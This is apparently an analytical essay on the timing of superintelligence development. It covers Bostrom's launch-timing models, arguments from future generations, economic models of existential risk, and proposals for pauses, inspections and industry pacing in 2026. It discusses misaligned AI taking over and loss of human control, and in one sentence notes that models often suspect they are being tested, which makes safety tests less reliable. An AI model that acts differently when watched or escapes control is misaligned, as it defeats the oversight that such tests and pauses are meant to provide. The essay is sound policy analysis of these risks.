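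People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have more to gain and less to lose. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. Bostrom argues that this view, which philosophers call prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch. People in poor countries are younger on average, but they still have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, so giving them extra weight doesn't favour delay.

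Bostrom considers the opposing view that a person has had a full life by about 70. On that view, a cure for ageing is worth much less, and young people's claim to reach 70 comes first, so the best launch date is much later. He replies that 70 years seems like enough because of the illness and loneliness of old age, which a successful superintelligence could cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

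But his argument from priority depends on who is worst off if nobody builds superintelligence. If a launch fails, children will have the shortest lives of all. Someone who gives priority to whoever ends up worst off could therefore argue for delay.

### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom advises developers to build advanced AI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. The easy safety improvements soon run out, so extending the pause brings smaller and smaller gains.

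In one of his scenarios, launching today would carry a 50% risk, but the system is still five years away. Safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, to 39%. The planner then pauses before launching. Work on the finished system cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, to 27%, and by 25% over the next year, to 20%. After that, progress slows to 5% a year again, and the planner launches, 1.3 years into the pause.

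If the planner could also skip the five years of development, the best choice would be to skip them and pause for the same 1.3 years, with a risk at launch of 26% instead of 20%. In this example, being "swift to harbor" means accepting six more percentage points of extinction risk to avoid five years of ordinary deaths, and the model probably overstates those deaths threefold.

The burst of safety progress is also an assumption. It's plausible, since researchers can't test a system that doesn't exist, but nobody has measured it. The plan also needs a developer to delay when the commercial and military rewards for launching are greatest. A leading company could pause until its rivals catch up, an option Bostrom likes because the pause ends by itself. But he says that today's leads last only a few months, less than the 1.3 years in the example.

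The death rate could also change around the time of the pause. If new weapons made the world more dangerous, the best pause would be shorter. If a treatment stopped ageing before the launch, the pause in the example would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and with a lower discount rate it could last decades in some scenarios.

Bostrom also lets the planner run safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The planner launches early after good results and waits after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to three and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly. Real tests are less reliable, because present models often suspect they are being tested.

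### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. Work may move to more careless developers or less cooperative countries. If a government exempts national security work, AI research may shift to the military and become less open and more focused on weapons. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress afterwards may be sudden and harder to control.

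A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Officials might likewise keep postponing the launch, especially if they were neither old nor ill. He thinks an international ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because the work could not continue in any country and enforcing the ban might require oppressive powers.

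In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that most of the items on Bostrom's list describe a failed pause. A proper pause would also cover chips and algorithms, and would end once experts agreed it was safe to continue. That is fair, but governments can't simply choose a perfect pause, just as companies can't simply choose a perfect launch. Bostrom's list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that going faster is safer, and he says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

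### Who counts

The most common objection is that the models leave out everyone who isn't born yet. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially strange coming from Bostrom, who gave enormous weight to future people in his 2003 paper on delayed technology. He thinks the disclaimer about moral views lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and deny responsibility for it. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Another critic called the standpoint "sociopathic" and pointed out that earlier generations, reasoning this way, would have gambled humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality.

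Bostrom replied in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole of morality. It may be one component of a wider view, and he thinks philosophers can make progress by studying one component at a time. He added that governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that his paper often fails to mention that its argument assumes this view, as when it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without saying for whom. They have a point, since many people will remember the analogy without the assumptions behind it.

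A small concern for future people greatly changes the results. One reader reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. The risk by then would be 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

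The same reader proposed a thought experiment. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the share of people a launch would kill. In the go/no-go model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find that trade monstrous, even though, unlike extinction, it leaves survivors to carry on. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he does not call a 97% risk acceptable. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may be different from allowing technology to advance.

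The person-affecting view has defenders too. One argued that the billions of people a pause could harm include readers' own parents, and that regulators who block a cure harm the patients who die without it. He rejected any calculation in which possible future people are so numerous that the living hardly count. He cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people agree with him, along with a survey in which participants, when asked plainly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. He also admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Other defenders accept the person-affecting view but oppose rushing to build advanced AI, because they think the risk is far above 50% or that people alive today want more than a long life.

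### Children, parents and the rest of the world

Jan Kulveit pointed out in the discussion that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom's models count only the length and quality of each person's own life.

Bostrom suspects that people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. This works for relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue, which he agrees belongs in a separate analysis. Häggström expects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for 1,000 years of life. They may be wrong about their own interests, but a model of what is good for people ought to explain why most of them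 would refuse what it recommends.

### Who gets the extra years

The models assume that everyone receives the cure for ageing. If only one person in ten received it, average life expectancy would still be 176 years and the cutoff 77%. But the other nine would face the danger and gain nothing, so their own cutoff would be zero. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received it, the average would rise by about four and a half hours.

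Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country and the people who launch the system might gain more than others, but treats this as outside the scope of his paper. He could reply that treatments usually get cheaper and that a superintelligence could make them very cheap, but that depends on who controls the superintelligence. Some readers feared that a few powerful people would use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. The models omit this outcome, and including it would lower every cutoff.

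### Waiting without losing everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice. That is a good objection to the go/no-go rule but not to the timing models, which include the option to wait. Those models support waiting if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky thinks. If the risk starts at 99% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the planner waits about 16 years. If safety work doesn't reduce the risk, the planner never launches.

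The disagreement is partly about whether people can make waiting less deadly. One suggestion is brain preservation, which Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. A reader remarked that Bostrom's reasoning makes a good case for it, since even a small chance of revival is worth a lot to someone who is otherwise certain to die, and a failed attempt kills nobody else. If everyone who died had their brain preserved, with a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, the planner in the basic model with 10% yearly safety progress would wait until the risk fell to 10% or less, instead of 19%.

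In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agreed that progress in brain preservation or longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain, but he worries that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen while people wait. He wrote that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, his moral view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach. Almost nobody chooses preservation, and even if one dying person in 100 did, the planner's 19% would barely change.

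## Moral arguments about future generations

In 2003, Bostrom compared speed with safety from the impersonal view, which also counts people not yet born. His conclusion was nearly the opposite of the one he drew from his 2026 models.

### Why safety beats speed over billions of years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument that seems to overwhelmingly favour haste. A sufficiently advanced civilisation could settle other star systems and give enormous numbers of people good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If future people were minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

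But that future could last for billions of years, so a delay costs only a thin slice of it, while extinction costs all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk costs as much, on average, as a delay of 10 million years:

1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

The acceptable risk of extinction depends on how long the future would last. The numbers of stars and people cancel out, because a year lost to delay and a year lost to extinction contain the same number of lives. By this reckoning, if the future would last about a billion years, bringing everything forward by 15 years justifies an extinction risk of about 1 in 67 million.

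Bostrom advises utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, to choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. He assumes that future lives will be worth living and that they count as much as present ones, though he thinks the conclusion would hold even with some discounting of the future. Similarly, in Jones's model, greater wealth justified less risk when he discounted the future less.

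### What earlier fusion changes in a long history

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to compare reaching good things sooner with changing where history leads. He draws the future as a curve whose height is the value of human life at each moment. The total value is the area under the curve, which equals the average height multiplied by the duration.

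An advancement moves the whole curve to the left, so that everything happens some years earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, people skip a few years at today's level and gain the same number at the final level:

gain ≈ (final level − present level) × years advanced

Unlike this formula, the value of survival depends on how long the future lasts, because reducing the risk of extinction raises the expected value of every later year. In Ord's example, the future lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. If most of those years are much better than the present, advancing all progress by one year is worth about as much as improving the odds of survival by one in a million.

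Suppose AI brings fusion forward from 2060 to 2045. If that somehow put the whole of civilisation 15 years ahead, it would justify a risk of about 1 in 67,000. But fusion adds only 0.4% to world consumption in the main MIT case. Even if that made life 0.4% better for 15 years, the benefit would justify a risk of only about 1 in 17 million:

0.004 × 15 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00000006

This assumes that life in the far future is no better than it is now. If it is better, the acceptable risk is even smaller. Developing fusion earlier also isn't a permanent improvement, since people would eventually have developed it anyway. Ord makes the same point about scientific discoveries in general.

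Advanced AI could bring forward much more than fusion. But on the same assumptions, even bringing all progress forward by a century would justify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. It would justify a 1% risk only if humanity's future were to last no more than about 10,000 years.

Faster progress may also bring humanity's end sooner, as Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If humanity will eventually destroy itself with some invention, advancing all progress by a year means reaching that invention a year sooner. Humanity then has the same history minus one present-day year, which is a loss. Ord doesn't claim to know whether humanity's end has a fixed date, and he points out that evidence of past progress can't settle the question. His argument also allows for advancing some kinds of progress, such as defensive technologies, ahead of others.

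### Hurrying through the dangerous period

A better argument for speed from the impersonal view is that it could make extinction less likely. The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses, so staying at the current level of technology isn't safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this with a hazard rate, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe at a given level of technology. It multiplies the hazard rate at each level by the time spent there and adds up the results. If the total is X, the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe altogether is e⁻ˣ.

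Suppose a level of technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If it takes 100 years to get past that level, the total risk is about 10%, and cutting the time to 50 years lowers it to about 5%. If technology stayed at that level forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

Speed helps in this way only if later levels of technology are safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that. As in Jones's model, people value survival more relative to consumption as they get richer, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". In their simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% now and peaks around 2049, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

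Their simulation also gives a rough limit on how much risk from AI would be acceptable. If advanced AI caused that ten-year leap, a one-off risk of about 1.1% would cancel the benefit. If AI carried the world past every remaining danger at once, it could justify a risk of up to 35%. That figure would be lower if the 35% includes the danger from AI itself.

The argument depends on several conditions, including that marginal utility falls quickly. When γ is above 1, the yearly risk eventually shrinks fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting survival. When γ is 1 or less, people never give up enough consumption for safety, and catastrophe is certain in the long run. It must also be possible to use new wealth to lower the risk without reducing present consumption.

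Governments also have to respond sensibly. One objection raised in an online discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, was that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that the fall in risk may never come if an AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger. Both problems are plausible for advanced AI, which companies and governments are racing to build.

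Progress in safety also has to speed up when technological progress does. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, danger grows with technology while protection improves only with time. Faster technological growth then reduces the chance of lasting survival to zero. AI could resemble this example if its capabilities improve faster than alignment research or the institutions that control it.

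Whether faster development increases total risk depends largely on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. If developing technology twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same because the risky period lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, good policy strengthens the case for speed, partly because one safety measure can cover several experiments at once. They acknowledge that this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

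In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), stopping permanently can lower the risk from introducing new technologies, because people never try the most dangerous ones. According to the same passage, faster growth raises this risk when the danger increases more than proportionally with speed.

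The risk that a misaligned superintelligence takes over soon after its launch comes mainly from introducing the technology. Launching sooner doesn't reduce that risk, but it does shorten people's exposure to other dangers. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 15-year delay adds about 1.5 percentage points of existential risk. If a successful launch would end that background risk, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 1.5 points. The 0.1% figure is a rough assumption, and the expert panel's forecasts offered little support for the hope that AI would remove other dangers.

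### The cost of never building it

Because existential risk includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, a permanent ban on advanced AI could itself be an existential catastrophe. Perhaps people can't settle other stars, or survive the next dangerous inventions, without AI's help. Building it is then better than never building it whenever the risk is below:

1 − value of the future without it ÷ value of the future with it

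If humanity would achieve only a tenth of its potential without advanced AI, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from building it would be 90%. Achieving the rest of that potential would justify far more risk than getting fusion earlier or advancing technology by ten years.

Like Bostrom's go/no-go rule, this formula leaves out the option of building advanced AI later. It also assumes that people couldn't reach the same future by other means, although a million years of ordinary research might achieve a great deal. The argument counts against a delay only if the delay might become permanent, a danger that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes seriously. If a delay had a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and a permanent ban would lose 90% of the future's value, the expected loss would be 4.5%. The delay would then have to cut the risk from AI by roughly 4.5 percentage points to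 be worthwhile. Nobody has good evidence for a figure like 5%, and to do that much damage, a ban would have to outlast every government that now exists.

### Objections to letting future people dominate

People who hold the person-affecting view reply that nobody suffers from never having existed. Bostrom noted in 2003 that, on this view, extinction is bad mainly because it would take about 40 years of life from each living person, making it a huge disaster but one comparable with poverty or disease. He added that the view favours speed if living people have some chance of surviving until technology can extend their lives enormously. *Superintelligence 27*, an online guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, says living people should become more cautious once long life extension looks likely, because they then have more to lose.

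Almost any major policy changes which couples have children and when, and therefore which people exist. So on the person-affecting view, a policy that made everyone miserable in 200 years might harm nobody, if different people would have lived without it. Most people would still think the policy wrong, which suggests that future lives matter in some way, though not necessarily as much as Bostrom's calculation requires.

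Another objection is that this reasoning gives too much weight to tiny probabilities. Bostrom says that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling the stars outweighs any effect on when it happens. He estimates that our supercluster could support 10³⁸ computer-based lives per century. Raising the probability of one such century by 10⁻²⁰ would then be worth 10¹⁸ lives on average, over 100 million times the number of people alive today. Taken literally, this could justify sacrificing everyone now living for an improvement too small to measure. Many people conclude that the method is flawed. But the objection does little to justify running the risk from AI, since a 1% or 10% chance of extinction isn't tiny.

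The future may also be much shorter than Bostrom imagines. In *Summary*, Harris (2023) describes how the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to only five. The value becomes astronomical only if later risk falls close to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to think it could, but it depends on good policy. If the risk remained at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect about 1,000 more years. By Ord's rough comparison, a century's advance in all progress might then justify a 10% risk.

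The future may also turn out badly. Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that an advanced civilisation would give people lives worth living. But such a civilisation could also be a permanent dictatorship or contain vast suffering. If the future has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is 60% of that of a future certain to be good. Survival is still worth a great deal, but so is improving the odds of a good future. Ord thinks that improving values before they become fixed could have very lasting effects. This is a reason to build advanced AI carefully, because whoever builds it may help to fix those values.

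### Someone unsure which view is right

On fusion, the uncertainty makes little difference, because the cutoff for getting it 15 years early is far below 1% on both views.

Deciding when to build advanced AI is harder. On a person-affecting view, which counts the deaths during a delay, we should wait as long as each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. On an impersonal view, we should wait as long as each year cuts it by more than the background risk, perhaps a tenth of a point, plus some allowance for the chance of a permanent ban. Someone unsure which view is right can therefore support waiting while safety work makes fast progress, but the views conflict when progress slows to between those two rates.

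Suppose a ten-year delay would lower the risk from AI by four percentage points but add one point of background risk. With a cure for ageing worth 1,400 years per person, the delay costs living people about 500 billion years of life on balance. If humanity could otherwise last a million years at its present size, the impersonal gain is about 250 trillion years. One way to combine the views is to multiply each result by the probability that the view is correct. Someone who gives the impersonal view only a 1% chance should then wait:

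1% × 250 trillion > 99% × 0.5 trillion

When the two views disagree, this method almost always favors the one with the larger numbers, the same problem that arises with tiny probabilities. It also assumes that a year of life has the same value on both views, but philosophers don't agree on how to make that comparison. Someone who instead follows whichever view they find more likely would launch if they were 60% confident in the person-affecting view, ignoring their 40% confidence in the other.

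One compromise is to imagine a parliament where each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. Delegates for the impersonal view might secure several years of delay in exchange for much more spending on medicine and brain preservation for people alive now. They probably couldn't secure a century of delay for a small reduction in risk, although simply multiplying probabilities by stakes could favor one. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that mixed views might or might not put safety first, depending on what else they included.

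## Models and proposals for slower development

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on how much safer researchers can make AI in the meantime. Economists have begun to model when pacing AI development would work, and two leading companies have done so on a small scale since the second half of 2026.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Economists call the danger of having a technology "state hazard" and the danger of introducing it "step hazard." With AI, state hazard adds up each month a powerful model is running. Each stronger model brings step hazard, which depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

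Suppose the route from today's models to advanced AI carries a total step hazard of 0.10, and each month on the way carries a state hazard of 0.01. If the route takes ten months, the hazards add up to 0.20, and the chance of catastrophe is:

1 − e⁻⁰·²⁰ = 18%

Taking 20 months leaves the step hazard at 0.10 but doubles the state hazard, bringing the total to 0.30 and the chance of catastrophe to 26%. Slowing down by itself therefore increases the risk, but it helps if researchers use the time well. If safety work halved both hazards throughout the 20 months, the total would be 0.15 and the chance of catastrophe 14%.

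### A ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who makes two promises. A risk ceiling limits the hazard in any month. A deadline limits how late each advance in capability may arrive, so that a rival country can't take the lead. Whether anyone can keep both depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

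In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Safety research builds up knowledge, K, which reduces the danger from every later model:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e⁻ᴷ

Each 0.69 added to K halves the hazard.

Gan's numerical scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control. Three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, so the leader can take up to 30 months.

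The ceiling is a hazard of about 0.05 a month for three leading companies combined. Without any safety research, the final model would exceed it 57-fold, so researchers must halve the hazard almost six times. At Gan's central value for productivity, and with all computing power devoted to safety, that takes 17.2 months. If productivity were less than 57% of the central value, the work wouldn't fit into the time available:

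17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57

No plan could then fulfill both promises. The actual requirement is higher, because a laboratory that puts all its resources into safety never builds the stronger model.

Gan therefore works out a plan called "learn-then-replay". The laboratory stops advancing for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. Then it follows its original development schedule, exactly a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the same research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the central value. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

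The 13% sounds modest only because the services grow so fast that most of their value comes late. Customers get nothing at all for the first 30 months. Many scientists and doctors are customers, so this version would interrupt the research that advanced AI is supposed to speed up. Gentler versions keep some services going but need safety research to be more productive:

| Plan | Lowest productivity that works (central value = 1) | Risk at the central value | Services lost over two years | Over five years |
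|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% of computing power to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
| A year of safety work, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

The most important inputs are judgements. The 75%, the 18 months and the year that a rival would need to catch up with a halted leader all come from the AI Futures Project. So does the guess that strict outside assessment would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan gets his central value by treating that regime as a one-year pause, which implies that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He also assumes that state and step hazard are equally large at full speed. The 8% result is therefore what one group's guesses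 imply, and Gan presents it that way. Most estimates of the risk are well below 75%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling were tightened to match, the same plan would leave a risk of about 0.6%.

The plan also relies on lessons from a weaker AI still applying to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way, the plan would need the productivity of safety research to be higher than the central value. The model covers risk only until AI outperforms the experts, so it leaves out any danger from the superintelligence that might follow.

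In the main scenario, a pause does the most good at the start, when the models are still weak and nearly all the danger lies ahead. In the last two months, pausing with ordinary safety work adds more danger than it removes. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the earlier lessons fade, the best time to pause moves to about the ninth month.

If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing development raise the risk. Limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research raises it by 5.4 percentage points. Making laboratories do their research with much older models raises it by 16.8 points, because dangerous models stay in use for longer.

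### Going slowly in order to learn

Gan's regulator knows how dangerous each model is, but in reality people would learn this as they went along. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a society that learns about a technology's harms over time and may not be able to undo its adoption after a disaster. They conclude that adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

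People also learn by using a technology, which is riskier than waiting if they can't reverse what they have done. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both learning by waiting and learning by use. They consider a company that knows more than its regulator and has more to gain, or less to lose, than society. Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology at each date and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the company itself.

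They prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows. A company that goes as fast as the limit allows does what the regulator would have done, while one that stays below it keeps the option to stop if bad news arrives, and that caution also benefits society. Under some technical conditions, the limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never want to replace halfway through.

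This supports the kind of limit that advocates of pacing want, but it doesn't show what speed is safe. It also assumes that a regulator can enforce the cap and that the company has no rivals.

### Rivals who keep going

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), adds a rival country that starts six months behind. About 81% of the rival's initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the rival has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. That gives the leader some room to slow down alone.

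But limits on the leader alone can make the world less safe. In Gan's example, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when the rival can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

Both countries do better if both pause, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Inspections can deter this if they reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond. However, computing power keeps growing during the pause, which cuts the time a cheating rival would need to catch up from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Inspections therefore have to become stricter and more expensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to almost 32 months.

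These dates depend on what Gan assumes each country has to gain, but they raise a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause for five years. A pause that long would need much cheaper inspections or a limit on the growth of computing power.

### From a letter to a six-week delay

In July 2026 employees of the leading laboratories wrote in a public letter that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people had signed it when it came out, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and that some people in the industry credited it when both companies later paused training after incidents with their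 agents.

Early in September, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026)). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* days later. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument corresponds to the case in Gan's model where later safety research is more productive.

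Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its competitors did. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators access to OpenAI too, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that he also committed OpenAI to writing a safety case, an explanation of why it is safe to proceed, before any training run likely to raise capability sharply. He said even a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, but pacing did not mean stopping.

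One of Amodei's reasons was that AI was getting better at building its own successors. He wrote that, mainly because of this, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that this faster progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. A slowdown from that speed need not mean slow progress. If AI's help had doubled a company's pace, for example, the company could halve that pace and still progress as fast as it did before AI helped.

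Both chief executives went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and he rejects comparing it to a dice roll with fixed odds. He still considers stopping development entirely neither feasible nor desirable. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of AI development.

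Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research runs continue during the delay.

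Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. Even so, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

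OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score means better prediction. The company has committed to publishing its progress on this measure. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

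Altman's limit might leave room for most of the scientific gains. Amodei's compressed century doesn't obviously need anything far beyond human understanding.

The actual slowdown so far is small. In Gan's scenario, a six-week pause by every company at the start would lower the risk from 75% to about 71%, or to 66% if they moved all their capability research to safety during the pause. Anthropic is only one company, and its 14-day wait is much shorter than the nine months that the AI Futures Project gives as an example of such a rule.

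### Objections to slowing down

Some critics doubt that the slowdown is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed in its October filing for a stock-market listing that it was delaying a model by more than a month. That makes the delay more believable, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but it also makes the November announcement less of a new sacrifice. Embedded evaluators could answer part of this criticism if they were free to publish their findings.

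Others think the plan requires too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he isn't reassured by a race in which other companies copy them. Earlier in the year, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

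A law would also be hard to enforce. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because work on understanding a model can also make it more capable. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said companies that want to slow down should do so without asking permission. Ynet reports that people outside the government suspect the large companies of wanting rules that shut out smaller competitors and open models.

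The objection about rivals is stronger against long delays than short ones. Trump dismissed the September warnings, saying that the United States leads China and that whoever wins in AI wins. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, which is close to the government, called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic for holding China back. American companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to a passage from Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A delay of a few months would probably not use up that lead, but a delay of several years would, unless China agreed to one too.

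Bostrom warned that progress could be sudden after a pause because chips keep improving during it. Gan finds that this growth in computing power can instead reduce the risk. An early one-year pause lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratories afterwards pass more quickly through the levels where models are most dangerous. A pause that starts after about the 13th month raises the risk. An early pause could also raise it if the danger of training stronger models grows disproportionately with speed, and nobody knows whether it does.

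### What a year's delay would cost science

If advanced AI makes research ten times as fast, it might seem that delaying it by a year would cost ten years of progress. The cost to any particular discovery is much smaller. Suppose a discovery needs R more years of ordinary research, and advanced AI arrives in a years and multiplies the speed of research by k. The discovery then comes after this many years:

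a + (R − a) ÷ k

Each year of delay in building advanced AI delays a discovery by 1 − 1/k years, where k is the factor by which AI speeds up the research. With a tenfold speed-up, which Amodei expects in biology, the discovery comes about 11 months later. With a speed-up of about 1.6, as in the example of a 20-year fusion programme, it comes a little over four months later.

A delay of that length would reduce the present value of fusion by about 2%. In the main MIT case, that is $75 billion, or about six hours of world output.

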